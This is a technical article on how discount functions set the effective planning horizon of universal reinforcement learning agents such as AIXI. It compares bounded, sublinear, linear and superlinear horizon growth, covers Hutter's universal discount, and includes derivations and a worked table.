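# Effective horizons and age-dependent discounting in universal agents

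## What does a universal agent maximize, and why does it discount the future?

A universal agent is an idealized reinforcement learner designed to learn to act well in any environment of a very broad class, usually every environment that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Such an agent collects rewards without end, so to compare courses of action it needs a rule for weighing rewards now against rewards far in the future. This rule is called the discount. It assigns a weight to each time step, and the weights shrink fast enough to keep the weighted total of rewards finite.

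The discount also determines how far ahead the agent looks, which is called its effective horizon. Under geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning and economics, the horizon stays the same number of steps throughout the agent's life. Under some other discounts, it grows as the agent ages. Several theorems about what universal agents can and cannot learn depend on this difference. Some give reasons to prefer a growing horizon, and others give reasons to avoid one.

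### The interaction cycle

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the standard model. Time runs in discrete steps k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and k is the agent's age. At step k the agent takes an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k between 0 and 1. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, the observations are camera and sensor readings, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

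The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy maps every possible history to a probability distribution over the next action. An environment maps every history, together with the latest action, to a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. In this general model, the next observation can depend on the whole history, so what happens at step 1,000 may depend on something the agent did at step 3. Most work on reinforcement learning instead assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. Some environments in the general model also contain traps that no later action can escape.

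Rewards may also come late. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of chess, where the agent receives no reward until the game ends, and then a single number that depends on whether it won, drew or lost. An agent that maximized only its next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

### AIXI

An agent that knew its environment could, given enough computing time, work out the expected reward of every policy and follow the best one. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for an agent that does not know its environment. It gives each computable environment ν a starting weight of 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Simple environments thus start with more weight: ten extra bits of program cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. The weighted sum of all these environments behaves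 like one large environment, the mixture ξ. AIXI is the optimal policy in ξ, which is how Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it. At the start of the agent's life this comes to

AIXI = arg max_π Σ_ν 2^(-K(ν)) · V_ν^π

where V_ν^π is the discounted reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, and "arg max" picks out the policy for which the sum is largest.

AIXI learns through Bayes' rule alone. As observations and rewards arrive, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to them, then rescales the weights. A deterministic environment that implied a different observation drops to zero weight at once, while a noisy one only loses some weight. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration either, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as implicitly solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. It chooses an unfamiliar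 action when the expected gains from what the action reveals outweigh the immediate loss. Those gains lie in the future, so their size depends on the discount.

No program can compute AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard, and Google DeepMind's book *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents it as one. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights above. A more specialized agent may do better in any particular environment. The optimality claim is also meaningful only with a specified time horizon or discounting scheme, a condition that *From AGI to ASI* lists among the core assumptions.

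The theory of AIXI does not determine the horizon, so it has to be chosen. In 2003 Hutter called this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the model, but the choice of prior is also significant. K(ν) depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Leike showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### From a sum of rewards to a discounted value

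An agent with no last step can't always choose between policies by maximizing the obvious quantity, total reward (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …), because the sum may be infinite. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and another earns 1 at every tenth step and 0 otherwise. The first policy is clearly better, but both totals are infinite, so total reward does not rank one above the other.

One solution is to give the agent a fixed lifetime of m steps and count only the rewards up to step m. This requires knowing m in advance, but as Hutter (2006) observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, how long people are willing to let a system run often depends on how well it performs. Another solution is a moving planning window, in which the agent counts only the next H rewards at every step, much as a chess program searches a fixed number of moves deep. But because the window moves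 forward with the agent, a plan that looked best at one step can stop looking best at the next.

Discounting lets every future reward count, but for less and less. Write γ_k for the non-negative weight on the reward at step k, and Γ_k for the remaining weight, the sum γ_k + γ_(k+1) + γ_(k+2) + … of all weights from step k onwards. In 2002 Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, introduced the form of value that the field now uses:

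V_k = (1/Γ_k) · (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + γ_(k+2) r_(k+2) + …)

Where the environment or the policy involves chance, V_k is the expectation of this quantity given the history so far.

The definition requires the weights to be summable, meaning that their total Γ_1 is finite. Weights can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite total. For the weights 1/k, 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, so is 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8, and each further doubling of the range adds at least another 1/2, so the sum grows without limit. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step would again have an infinite total. The quadratic discount, γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), is summable. Its first weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms cancel, the first n weights add up to 1 − 1/(n+1), and the whole series sums to 1. The same cancellation from step k onwards gives Γ_k =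 1/k. Hutter's universal discount, covered in a later section, comes close to the 1/k boundary while staying summable.

Summable weights keep the totals finite and also limit the influence of the distant future. The rewards from step m onwards can contribute at most Γ_m to the weighted sum, and Γ_m tends to zero, so sufficiently distant rewards cannot reverse a comparison that earlier rewards have settled by a clear margin. Together with bounded rewards and finite sets of actions and observations, summability guarantees that every environment has an optimal policy. Leike takes this result from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) discusses a proposal to do without summable weights by weighting all rewards equally and leaving any preference for early rewards to the environment. The proposal works only for environments whose expected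 rewards die away over time, which excludes the steady earner above.

A universal agent could maximize something other than a reward sum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI for utility functions over whole histories, which include the discounted reward sum. This version needs the utility function to be continuous for an optimal policy to exist. Roughly, two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The discounted reward sum meets this condition when the discount is summable, because histories that agree up to step m can differ in discounted reward by at most Γ_(m+1).

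### Why divide by the remaining weight?

Dividing by Γ_k does not change what the agent does. At age k, it divides every policy's weighted sum by the same positive number, and, as Lattimore and Hutter note, rescaling a discount never changes the ranking of policies.

The division matters when comparing values at different ages. Under the quadratic discount without normalization, a policy that earns 1 at every step from age 1,000 on has a value of Γ_1000 = 0.001 at that age, and a policy that earns nothing has a value of 0. At age one million, the gap is one millionth. Hutter points out that unnormalized values converge to zero in every environment and for every policy. Much of the theory concerns whether the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value vanishes as the agent ages, and with unnormalized values it would vanish even for an agent that did nothing useful. With normalization,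 the two policies have values of 1 and 0 at every age, so an agent can close the gap only by behaving better.

After the division the weights from step k onwards sum to 1, so V_k is a weighted average of future rewards and always lies between 0 and 1. For a given sequence of rewards it also obeys a simple recursion:

V_k = (γ_k/Γ_k) · r_k + (Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k) · V_(k+1)

The current value is therefore a weighted average of the present reward and the value one step later. Under the geometric discount γ_k = γ^k, with γ below 1, the present reward has weight 1 − γ at every age. Under the quadratic discount, its weight at age k is 1/(k+1), which falls from 1/2 at age 1 to 1/100 at age 99.

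### Absolute and sliding weights

In the definition of V_k, the reward at step 100 has weight γ_100 whether the agent is at step 1 or step 99. Economists have more often used sliding weights, which depend only on the reward's delay from the present, as in Paul Samuelson's discounted utility model of 1937. With sliding weights, a preference can reverse just because time has passed. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, yet prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. The paper's main theorem is that plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if the weights used at age k are, from step k onwards, a positive multiple of those used at age 1. Absolute weights, like those in V_k, satisfy this condition because they are the same at every age. Sliding weights satisfy it only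 if shifting the whole sequence by one step multiplies it by a constant. Each weight is then a fixed fraction of the one before, which is geometric discounting. Robert Strotz had proved the corresponding result for continuous time in 1955.

The moving window is a sliding discount, with weight 1 on the next H rewards and 0 on the rest, and it is not geometric. Lattimore and Hutter construct a worst case for it, in which an agent with H = 2 can collect a single payoff at any step: 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. Waiting earns nothing. At step 1 the agent plans to wait once and take 2/3. At step 2 its window includes the 3/4, so it plans to wait once more. It waits forever and its total reward is zero. For a geometric agent with γ = 0.9, the discounted payoffs at the first four steps are 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, and they keep falling after that. This agent plans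 to collect at step 3 and does so when step 3 comes. With quadratic weights the discounted payoff at step k is 1/(k+1)², which is largest at step 1, so that agent takes its 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter concede that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom run into serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few strategic games have such a reward structure.

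## What is an effective horizon, and how long is it under each discount?

Most summable discounts give every future reward some weight, so there is no step after which the agent ignores all rewards. The effective horizon is therefore defined as the number of steps until only a stated share of the remaining weight Γ_k, usually one half, is left.

In 2002 Hutter described it loosely as the distance at which the weight of the nearer rewards balances the weight of everything beyond them. The 2006 paper by Hutter has an exact version, in which the effective horizon at age k is the smallest number of steps h with

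Γ_(k+h) ≤ ½ · Γ_k

Under the quadratic discount, Γ_k = 1/k. The remaining weight is 1/4 at age 4 and falls to half that, 1/8, at step 8. The effective horizon at age 4 is therefore four steps, covering the rewards at steps 4 to 7.

The choice of one half is arbitrary, so the ε-effective horizon H_k(ε) allows any fraction ε. It is the smallest h for which Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k ≤ ε. Leike uses this definition, as do Kim and Lee, who write η instead of ε. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on running small universal agents in a web browser, describes the horizon as how far ahead an agent must look to account for a share 1 − ε of the available return.

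Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use a similar symbol with the opposite meaning. Their H_t(p) is the smallest h for which the rewards from step t to step t + h carry more than a share p of the remaining weight, so p is the share covered rather than the share left. Mixing up the two conventions can cause large errors. For example, one of their proofs uses H_t(1/4), which under the quadratic discount is about a third of the agent's age, whereas the horizon that leaves a quarter of the weight uncovered is three times the agent's age.

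### How much can rewards beyond the horizon matter?

Suppose two policies have the same expected rewards from step k up to step k + H − 1, and differ in any way at all after that. When one subtracts their values at age k, the first H terms cancel:

V_k − V'_k = (1/Γ_k) · [γ_(k+H) · (r_(k+H) − r'_(k+H)) + γ_(k+H+1) · (r_(k+H+1) − r'_(k+H+1)) + …]

Each difference in expected reward lies between −1 and 1, so the sum in square brackets is at most Γ_(k+H) in size. Hence

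|V_k − V'_k| ≤ Γ_(k+H)/Γ_k

If H is the ε-effective horizon, the right-hand side is at most ε by definition. For example, at age 100 under the quadratic discount, two policies that earn the same rewards up to step 1,999 differ in value by at most 0.05. The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because the gap is exactly Γ_(k+H)/Γ_k if one policy earns 1 at every later step and the other earns nothing.

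Leike proves this bound and also shows that counting only the first H rewards lowers a policy's value by at most ε. An agent can therefore plan over a finite number of steps and lose at most ε. At age k, it picks the policy with the highest weighted reward over the next H steps. The optimal policy collects all but at most ε of its value in those steps, so the chosen policy collects at least that much too. Later rewards can't reduce this total because they are never negative. Kim and Lee use the same truncation in an agent that learns by predicting its own future return. The agent would have to wait forever to observe a full return, but it can observe an H-step return after H steps, and the two differ by at most η.

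The guarantee applies to the value at age k. Leike points out that a policy within ε of optimal at the start need not be within ε of optimal later. The rewards after step k + H have little weight at age k, but once the agent reaches age k + H they make up its entire value. A plan made without considering them may be worthless by then, so the agent has to keep extending its plan as it ages.

### Geometric discounting and bounded horizons

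With γ_k = γ^k, the remaining weight is a geometric series that sums to Γ_k = γ^k/(1 − γ). Dividing the remaining weight at step k + h by the remaining weight at step k gives

Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k = γ^h

The age k has dropped out. Setting γ^h equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives a half-weight horizon of

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

which is 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. Strictly, the definition asks for a whole number, so 13.5 becomes 14. For a general ε, ln(1/ε) replaces ln 2. The horizons for ε = 0.05 are then 59, 299 and 2,995 steps, a little over four times as long.

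The introduction to Hutter's 2006 paper gives the geometric horizon as roughly ln(1/γ). This must be a slip, since the formula would give 0.05 steps at γ = 0.95 and would shrink as γ approached 1, and the paper's table has the correct formula. Hutter also writes that an agent with γ = 0.95 can't or won't plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. That is a fair reading of the half-weight horizon, but 36% of the weight still lies more than 20 steps away. Such an agent would give up an immediate reward of 0.2 for a reward of 1 that comes 30 steps later, because 0.95^30 is about 0.21.

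In Leike's terminology, a horizon is bounded if, for each ε, some fixed number of steps is long enough at every age. Geometric discounts and many others have bounded horizons. Kim and Lee give a sufficient condition: from some age onwards, each weight is at most λ times the one before, for a fixed λ below 1. From then on, h steps cut the remaining weight to at most λ^h of its original size, so the horizon is no longer than that of a geometric discount with γ = λ. The condition isn't necessary, because the weights 1, 1, ½, ½, ¼, ¼, … have a half-weight horizon of two steps at every age but fail the condition, since every second weight equals its predecessor.

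### Horizons that grow more slowly than age

The effective horizon grows without limit if the ratio γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1, as Hutter noted in 2002. Once neighbouring weights are nearly equal, a fixed span of, say, 100 steps is followed by thousands of weights almost as large. The span's share of the remaining weight therefore tends to zero, so no fixed span can keep covering half of it. The ratio for the quadratic discount is k/(k+2), which tends to 1, while for a geometric discount it stays at γ.

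The horizon can also grow when the ratio does not converge. Hutter constructs a discount whose weight is constant between powers of two and falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the age passes one. Doubling the age halves the remaining weight, apart from small rounding effects, so the horizon stays close to the agent's age.

A growing horizon can still fall further and further behind the agent's age. Leike includes an example, the discount γ_k = e^(-√k)/√k. An integral approximates the sum of its weights well:

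Γ_k ≈ ∫ from k to ∞ of e^(-√x)/√x dx = 2e^(-√k)

The share left after h steps is therefore about e^(√k − √(k+h)). It reaches ε when √(k+h) = √k + ln(1/ε), and squaring both sides gives

H_k(ε) ≈ 2√k · ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))²

For ε = ½, the horizon at age k is about 1.39√k + 0.5 steps. At age 100 it is 14 steps, about the same as under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95. By age 10,000 it has grown to 139 steps but fallen from 14% to 1.4% of the agent's age.

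Leike's table gives √k · ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))² for this discount, without the factor 2, although it lists the same remaining weight of 2e^(-√k). At age 10,000 the printed formula gives about 70 steps for ε = ½, but about 71% of the weight remains after 70 steps. The horizon grows in proportion to √k with or without the missing factor.

### Quadratic and power discounts

For the quadratic discount the calculation is exact. Since Γ_k = 1/k,

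Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k = k/(k+h)

and this is at most ε once h reaches (1/ε − 1) · k. The half-weight horizon therefore equals the agent's age, and the horizon for ε = 0.05 is 19 times its age. An agent at age 1,000 has half of its remaining weight on the next 1,000 steps, half of what is then left on the 2,000 steps after those, and half of the rest on the next 4,000. Each halving takes as long as the agent's whole life up to that point.

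Other power discounts have the form γ_k = k^(-1-a), with a above 0. Replacing the sum by an integral again gives Γ_k ≈ k^(-a)/a, so the share left after h steps is about (k/(k+h))^a. Setting this equal to ½ gives

h ≈ (2^(1/a) − 1) · k

and for a general ε the factor is ε^(-1/a) − 1. With a = 1 this is the quadratic case again. With a = 2 the half-weight horizon is only 0.41k. With a = 0.5 it is 3k, and with a = 0.1 it is 1,023k. The horizon is proportional to age in every case, but the constant depends heavily on a. In 2003 Hutter described the horizon under discounts of this kind simply as growing like k, which is right about the rate and leaves out a factor of a thousand at a = 0.1. At smaller ε the constants spread even further apart. For ε = 0.05 the horizon is 3.5k at a = 2, 399k at a = 0.5 and about ten trillion times k at a = 0.1.

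Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, see an advantage in not having to assign an arbitrary fixed horizon. Choosing γ = 0.99 for a geometric discount fixes the horizon at about 69 steps, whatever a step represents. Under a power discount with a = 1, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age instead, but the designer still sets the multiple of that age by choosing a.

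The horizon's growth depends on using absolute weights. Lamont and colleagues also consider hyperbolic discounting, a sliding discount with power-law weights that economists use to model human impatience. If a reward d steps away has weight 1/(1+d)², the immediate reward carries 61% of the total weight, so the half-weight horizon is one step at every age. The absolute weights 1/k² form the same sequence when the agent is at step 1, so the horizon there is also one step, but by age 1,000 it is about 1,000 steps.

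### A horizon that grows faster than age

Letting a shrink towards zero brings the power discount closer to 1/k, whose weights have an infinite total. The discount γ_k = 1/(k ln² k), which starts at k = 2 because ln 1 is zero, lies closer to that boundary than any power discount and is still summable. Hutter's 2006 table lists it as near-harmonic, a name that Hutter had used in 2003 for k^(-(1+ε)). The integral of 1/(x ln² x) from k to infinity is 1/ln k, so

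Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k ≈ ln k / ln(k+h)

The remaining weight halves by the step whose logarithm is twice ln k, which is k². The half-weight horizon is therefore k² − k, or roughly k². At age 1,000, the remaining weight halves by step 10^6, again by step 10^12 and a third time by step 10^24. For ε = 0.05, the horizon is about k^20, which is 10^20 steps at age 10. The truncation bound still holds for this discount but is of little practical help, because an agent that wanted a guarantee of 0.05 would have to plan over all those steps.

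### The quasi-horizon

The effective horizon is awkward to use in proofs because finding it means searching for the first h that meets a condition. Hutter often uses the quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k, instead. This is how many steps the remaining weight would last if every future reward had the same weight as the present one. It is also the reciprocal of γ_k/Γ_k, the weight of the present reward in the normalized value.

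For a geometric discount, the quasi-horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which reinforcement learning practitioners usually quote as the effective horizon. It is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99, somewhat longer than the half-weight horizons of 13.5 and 69. For γ close to 1, about 37% of the weight remains after 1/(1 − γ) steps. The quasi-horizon is about 2√k for Leike's intermediate example, k + 1 for the quadratic discount, about k/a for power discounts, and about k ln k for the near-harmonic discount.

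Hutter's paper leaves open how the effective horizon and the quasi-horizon are formally related. If the weights never increase, the effective horizon is at least half the quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k. This is because the first h weights from step k add up to at most h · γ_k, so they can reach half of Γ_k only if h is at least Γ_k/(2γ_k).

The effective horizon can also be much longer than the quasi-horizon. At age 1,000 under the near-harmonic discount, the quasi-horizon is about 6,900 steps and the effective horizon about 999,000. The gap is limited if the quasi-horizon never exceeds C times the agent's age, for some constant C. The step at age i then uses up at least a fraction 1/(C·i) of the remaining weight. Over h steps from age k, these losses compound and leave at most a fraction (k/(k+h))^(1/C) of the weight that remained at age k. The effective horizon is therefore at most (2^C − 1) · k,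 rounded up to a whole step. Power discounts come close to this limit, with C = 1/a.

### The four growth classes

The table gives half-weight horizons, rounded to the nearest step. All rows except the geometric and quadratic ones use the integral approximations, which overstate the horizon by up to about 10% at age 10 and by very little at the later ages.

| Discount | Growth class | Horizon at age k | Age 10 | Age 1,000 | Age 100,000 |
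|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | bounded | 13.5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | bounded | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | bounded | 693 | 693 | 693 | 693 |
| e^(-√k)/√k | sublinear | 1.39√k + 0.5 | 5 | 44 | 439 |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k+1)) | linear | k | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Power, a = 0.5 | linear | 3k | 30 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Power, a = 0.1 | linear | 1,023k | 10,230 | 1,023,000 | 102 million |
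| Near-harmonic, 1/(k ln² k) | faster than linear | k² − k | 90 | 999,000 | 10 billion |

A sublinear horizon grows without limit, but its ratio to the agent's age tends to zero. A linear horizon stays between two fixed positive multiples of age, and a superlinear horizon eventually exceeds every fixed multiple. The horizon of Hutter's universal discount is also superlinear and grows faster than any computable function.

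The class does not determine which horizon is longer at a particular age. At age 10, the geometric agent with γ = 0.999 looks 693 steps ahead and the quadratic agent only 10. The quadratic agent overtakes it at age 693.

Replacing one half with a smaller ε lengthens the horizon but leaves each discount in the table in the same class, because repeated halving brings the remaining weight below any positive ε. For ε = 0.05, five halvings are enough, since they leave 1/32 of the weight. If each halving takes at most c steps, five take at most 5c, so a bounded horizon stays bounded. If each halving multiplies the agent's age by at most 1 + C, five multiply it by at most (1 + C)^5, so the horizon is still at most a fixed multiple of age.

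Some discounts belong to none of the four classes. Under a fixed lifetime of m steps with equal weights, the half-weight horizon is (m − k + 1)/2, which shrinks as the agent ages. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a fixed lifetime also makes asymptotic analysis impossible, because no rewards count after step m. Hutter constructs another such discount by alternating between two discounts. In round n, the weights fall geometrically until the quasi-horizon is less than 1/n of the agent's age, and then near-harmonically until it is more than n times the agent's age. The weights never increase and their total is finite, but the quasi-horizon alternates between ever smaller fractions and ever larger multiples of the agent's age.

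## Why did Hutter want the horizon to grow with age, and what is his universal discount?

Hutter wanted the horizon to grow with age partly because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. In 2006 Hutter gave the example of board games, where a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess. A designer who knows that the agent will play chess can choose a longer horizon, but the designer of a universal agent doesn't know what the agent will face. The computable environments include tasks that give reward only after a thousand steps, or a billion.

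Suppose an agent can choose once between a reward of 1/2 at every step from now on and N steps of work without reward, followed by a reward of 1 at every step. At age k the first option is worth 1/2 and the second is worth Γ_(k+N)/Γ_k, so the agent accepts the work only if N is shorter than its half-weight horizon. A geometric agent with γ = 0.99 accepts 68 steps of work and refuses 69 at every age. A quadratic agent accepts 1,000 steps of work only from age 1,001 onwards.

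Moving γ closer to 1 only postpones the problem. Hutter adds that the policy obtained in the limit γ → 1 can perform very poorly, so the designer must choose some γ below 1 in advance, with no rule for choosing it. The agent also cannot raise γ as it ages, because its plans would become inconsistent. By the theorem on consistent plans in the first section, a horizon can grow without this inconsistency only if the discount weights are attached to absolute time steps.

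An infinite horizon fails for a different reason. In 2003 Hutter described an agent that can earn l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row, where a working day pays 0 and a holiday pays 1. With a known lifetime of 110 days, the agent does best by working for 10 days and resting for the remaining 100. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would earn it only 72. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before resting, and in the limit of an infinite lifetime it works forever and earns nothing. Under a summable discount, endless work has value 0 and any holiday has positive value, so the optimal policy stops working at some point.

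### A horizon without a preset time-scale

Geometric discounting also requires the designer to choose a time-scale, the quasi-horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. A robot with γ = 0.99 that acts once a second has an effective horizon of 69 seconds. If an engineer speeds up its control loop to a hundred actions a second, the same discount shortens that horizon to 0.69 seconds, although the robot's tasks have not changed. The faster robot has taken a hundred times as many steps after any given number of seconds, so under a power discount its horizon is a hundred times as many steps, which is the same number of seconds as before.

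Hutter's 2003 paper describes this as limiting the agent's farsightedness to a multiple of the length of its history. According to the paper, the multiple should be close to one, since any other value would need its own justification. That counts against a power discount such as k^(-1.1), whose horizon is 1,023 times the agent's age.

Hutter adds in both papers that people aged k years seem not to plan for more than perhaps the next k years. Lattimore and Hutter also write that humans generally become less myopic as they grow older, and give this as a reason to allow discounts with a growing horizon. This is the weakest part of the case. Neither of Hutter's papers offers data for the pattern, and it can't hold late in life, since few 85-year-olds plan 85 years ahead. Even where it holds, it may reflect what people have learned and how long they expect to live. A universal agent would account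 for such things through its beliefs about the environment, whatever its discount.

### The quadratic discount as uncertainty about survival

A better argument for the quadratic discount starts from the chance that the agent dies. Hutter notes in his 2003 paper that if the agent survives each step with probability γ, geometric discounting is appropriate, because the agent is alive to collect the reward at step k with probability γ^(k−1). But the designer seldom knows γ.

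The designer can instead spread belief over all values of γ between 0 and 1. Let the prior density be 2(1 − γ), which is highest at γ = 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at γ = 1. The probability of being alive at step k is then the average of γ^(k−1) under this density:

∫ from 0 to 1 of 2(1 − γ) · γ^(k−1) dγ = 2/k − 2/(k+1) = 2/(k(k+1))

This is the quadratic discount times 2, and the factor 2 has no effect on the agent's choices. A uniform prior gives

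∫ from 0 to 1 of γ^(k−1) dγ = 1/k

which is not summable. An agent with a known survival probability γ lives for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and under the uniform prior the average of 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. Under the prior 2(1 − γ) it is exactly 2 steps.

The horizon grows with age because each step the agent survives is evidence that its risk of dying is low. Its expected life is only two steps at the start, but the expectation rises as it survives. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has reached step k should put its chance of surviving to the next step at k/(k+2), which is one in three at step 1 and 99.8% at step 1,000. The expected number of steps it has left, counting the present one, is k + 1, which is the quasi-horizon of the quadratic discount.

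The same calculation covers the other power discounts. A prior density proportional to (1 − γ)^a gives weights that fall like k^(-1-a), so a smaller exponent a means that the designer puts more prior probability on near-certain survival. If the designer is sure that γ is at most 0.999, the horizon stops growing at around 693 steps, as under a geometric discount with γ = 0.999. The derivation supports a horizon that grows without limit only if the designer cannot rule out survival probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, and it is debatable whether this holds for a physical machine.

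Biologists and economists know a continuous-time version of this argument. If an animal faces a constant hazard rate λ, it survives for a time t with probability e^(−λt). Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that when the rate is unknown and has an exponential prior with mean m, the average survival probability is 1/(1 + mt), which is hyperbolic discounting. This discount corresponds to the one from the uniform prior above, and it is not summable either. A prior density proportional to λ near λ = 0, such as a gamma distribution with shape 2, gives a weight that falls like 1/t², the counterpart of the quadratic discount.

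The preference reversals usually associated with hyperbolic discounting come from sliding weights. An agent would have sliding weights, and would change its plans, if it went back to its original prior at every step as if it had learned nothing from surviving. Updating on its own survival gives an agent absolute weights, so it keeps to its plans.

The derivation also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect its risk of dying. When they do, as for a robot near the edge of a cliff, the risk belongs in the model of the environment, where death is a state that gives zero reward from then on. AIXI's mixture already includes environments in which rewards stop at a random time, so an agent that also discounts for mortality counts the same risk twice.

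### The universal discount

A horizon proportional to age might serve every practical need, Hutter wrote in 2003, but building such a limit into the agent from the start was uncomfortable from a theoretical point of view. The paper favours a different choice, the universal discount:

γ_k = 2^(-K(k))

K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number k. The formula weights time steps the way AIXI's prior weights environments, so a step gets a large weight if a short program outputs its number.

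The programs in this definition are self-delimiting, meaning no valid program is the beginning of another. This makes the weights summable. Suppose someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The flips begin with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(-ℓ), and since no program begins another, at most one can come up. The probabilities of all programs therefore add up to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality. Different numbers have different shortest programs, so the weights 2^(-K(k)) also add up to at most 1. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes the inequality in a formalization of Kolmogorov complexity for the proof checker HOL4.

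Writing k in binary takes about log₂ k bits, and a self-delimiting program needs up to about 2 log₂ log₂ k more to state how many digits follow. Hence

2^(-K(k)) ≥ c/(k · (log₂ k)²)

for some positive constant c and every k above 1. In the other direction, Hutter notes that the weight is at most 1/k for most k. This follows from summability. The steps between n and 2n together have a weight that tends to zero as n grows, so only a vanishing fraction of them can each have a weight above 1/k. At most steps, then, the universal discount lies between the near-harmonic discount and the 1/k boundary. At steps with unusually short descriptions it rises far above 1/k.

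### Why is there a largest discount of this kind?

The name "universal" refers to a property called dominance. If γ is any summable discount that a computer can approximate from below, there is a positive constant c with

2^(-K(k)) ≥ c · γ_k for every k

Approximating a weight from below means producing estimates that never decrease and converge to the true weight. A computer can do this for 2^(-K(k)) by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of each one that outputs k. The shortest length found so far is never less than K(k) and eventually equals it. We cannot tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might later output k.

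It is surprising that a largest discount exists, because there is no slowest convergent series. Given any summable discount, we can build a new one by putting a weight of 1/2 at a step where the old weight is below 1/4, a weight of 1/4 at a later step where the old weight is below 1/16, a weight of 1/8 at a still later step where it is below 1/64, and so on, with zero at every other step. The new weights add up to 1, but at the chosen steps they exceed the old weights by factors of more than 2, 4, 8 and so on, so no constant c can make the old discount dominate the new one. If the old weights are computable, so are the new ones, and therefore the computable summable discounts have no largest member.

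The new weights still exist when the construction is run against the universal discount, but a computer can no longer approximate them from below. The construction requires finding steps where the universal discount's weight is small, and estimates that only rise can never confirm that a weight is small. An estimate of 1/1,024 may later rise to 1/4 when a shorter program halts.

That blocks the counterexample. To build a largest member, one can list every program that approximates weights from below and make each ignore any increase that would take its total above 1. The list then contains every such discount with a total of at most 1. Multiply the nth discount by 2^(-n) and add the results. A computer can approximate this sum from below, its total is at most 1, and at every step it is at least 2^(-n) times the nth discount. A discount with a larger total can first be scaled down, which changes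 only the constant factor. This construction fails for exactly computable discounts because no program can identify which programs always finish their calculations. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the sum and 2^(-K(k)) differ by at most a constant factor.

### How far ahead does the universal discount look?

According to the table of horizons in Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the universal discount's remaining weight falls more slowly than any computable function, and its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. The 2003 paper calls this the largest horizon possible for a reward sum that is guaranteed to be finite and that a computer can approximate from below. It gives no proof, and dominance alone does not prove the claim, because multiplying a discount by a constant greater than 1 raises every weight without changing the horizon.

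A short argument proves a version of the claim. Let f be any strictly increasing computable function, such as f(k) = k². A program that outputs i becomes a program that outputs f(i) + 1 with the addition of some fixed number of bits c, so

K(f(i) + 1) ≤ K(i) + c

The weight at step f(i) + 1 is therefore at least 2^(-c) times the weight at step i. Now add this up over all i from k onwards. The steps f(k) + 1, f(k+1) + 1, f(k+2) + 1, … are all different and all lie beyond f(k), so

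Γ_(f(k)+1) ≥ 2^(-c) · Γ_k

At every age k, at least a fraction 2^(-c) of the remaining weight lies beyond step f(k), so the ε-effective horizon reaches past f(k) if ε is less than 2^(-c).

The guaranteed fraction depends on f and is smaller for functions with longer programs. If squaring a number and adding 1 takes 30 extra bits, the argument guarantees that at least about a billionth of the remaining weight lies beyond k². The argument so far proves nothing for a fixed ε such as one half.

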